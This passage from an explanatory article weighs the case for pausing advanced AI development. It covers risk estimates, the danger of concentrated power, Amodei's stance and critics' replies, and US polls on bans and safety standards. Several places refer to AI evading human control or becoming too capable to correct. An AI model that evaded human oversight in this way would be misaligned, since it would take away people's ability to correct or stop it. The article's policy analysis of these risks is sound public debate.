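100 million ÷ 8 billion = 1.25 percentage points

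Someone who thinks a pause would cut the risk from 10% to 5% should accept that trade-off, but the typical forecaster in the 2022 tournament, who put the total risk at 0.38%, should reject it. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for a pause, while a chance that the pause would cause a war would weaken it.

Advocates of a pause would reduce the loss by letting people keep existing models and develop narrow systems, such as self-driving cars. Alexander accepts a short pause but worries about a very long one. In 2023 he gave AI about a 20% chance of destroying the world, but thought that without AI there was more than a 50% chance of human extinction or severe decline within a century, from engineered diseases and other causes. Matthew Barnett warned in the same debate that temporary bans can become permanent. Alexander thinks treaties are more likely to collapse than to last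 too long, citing, among other examples, the last major US–Russian nuclear arms treaty, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026.

The objection about power may be the hardest to answer, because a government that can find every large group of chips, question researchers and ban certain ideas could abuse those powers. Putting AI under central control to guard against superintelligence also conflicts with spreading it widely to guard against people who would use it to dominate others, a problem described in a passage that readers quoted in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. Scher and colleagues reply that continued racing would concentrate power much more, since it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict some research. Their reply is a good one if superintelligence is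 close, but if it is far off or impossible, people would bear the risk of abuse and get little protection.

### Would Amodei want a pause if everyone joined?

Amodei argues that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", citing authoritarian rivals, lost benefits and his belief that companies can build AI safely. In thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz repeats Alexander's request that Amodei say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included every relevant party. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei would still object, but Amodei does not answer the question in his essay.

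If every country joined the pause and inspectors could verify that none was cheating, no authoritarian state could build advanced AI first. A conditional pause would still delay the benefits, which is a real drawback, but it would not necessarily cancel them. Amodei's answer would therefore depend mostly on his belief that companies can build advanced AI safely. He writes that with the right choices, people can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not explain why he believes this or how he would find out if he was wrong.

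Amodei has also put the chance that something will go catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%, according to Scher and colleagues. The two statements are compatible if the estimate describes the world as it is and "very small" describes what careful companies could achieve. But a universal pause would give people time to bring the risk down to that level, and Amodei said in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce it. He could reply that researchers would use the time better if they had new models to study. That would favour pacing over a pause, but only if each new model helps safety research more than it adds to the risk.

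He has also promised that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Authoritarian states would still be competing then, so the promise implies that some level of danger would outweigh the fear of losing to them. On this point, he disagrees with advocates of a pause about how great the danger is and who should decide whether to stop.

### What the polls asked

Advocates on both sides say the public agrees with them. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey in which 1,007 likely US voters had to choose between policies. The institute, which advocates safety rules, describes the choices as follows.

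| Choice put to voters | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security standards, or no regulation | 78% to 8% for standards |
| Mandatory standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | 66% to 21% for standards |
| The same ban, or no regulation | 63% to 17% for the ban |
| Agree or disagree that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 82% agree, 8% disagree |

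Voters preferred standards to a ban by three to one. But the standards included guardrails to prevent AI from evading human control, and supporters of a pause say nobody can provide these for a superintelligence. Voters who chose standards may have thought they were getting the main benefit of a pause without its drawbacks. The 82% who opposed building uncontrolled superhuman AI endorsed something close to the 2025 Statement. However, the question mentioned no drawbacks, and people tend to agree with such statements.

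The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, surveyed 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025 for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported "an immediate pause on development until safety is proven". Respondents could support both. Under current conditions, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI, including 30% who said nobody should ever develop it. The institute had first told respondents that many researchers thought AI could go from expert to superhuman within months or even weeks. It also told them that supporters expected "enormous benefits" and critics warned of "extreme risks".

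The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went beyond these results when he said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The survey classed 16% of adults as "bought into" continued development of superhuman AI.

Wording matters in other polls too. In Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 63% said yes when asked whether AI could soon be used dangerously, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that people saw both risks and benefits. In 2023, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 49% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast and 30% thought the pace was fine, while an AI Policy Institute poll found 72% in favour of slowing down. Americans seem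 to want more caution, but the polls do not show that most would choose a pause over strict rules they believed would work.

### Alignment and enforcement

Manheim concluded from the 2023 debate that the two sides differed much more in their predictions than in their values. Disagreement over two predictions explains most of the dispute.

| | Countries could enforce a pause | Countries could not enforce a pause |
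|---|---|---|
| Careful companies can align superintelligence as they go | Safeguards and pacing are enough, and a pause mostly delays the benefits | Safeguards and pacing are enough, and a pause could hand the lead to careless developers |
| Alignment needs years of work before anyone goes further | A pause is the best choice | Every option is bad, and slowing down where possible may be the least bad |

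Amodei is on the top row, and MIRI's governance team is in the box where a pause is the best choice. Kokotajlo is harder to place because he thinks a pause could be enforced but probably won't happen, and he doesn't expect people to solve alignment in time.

Governments could test the prediction about enforcement fairly soon. Without first agreeing to a pause, the United States and China could try to trace a sample of each other's chips, or let inspectors test monitoring equipment in a few data centres. The prediction about alignment is harder to test. Researchers can check whether their methods keep working as models improve, but if the advocates of a pause are right, the result that matters most would come from a system too capable for anyone to correct.
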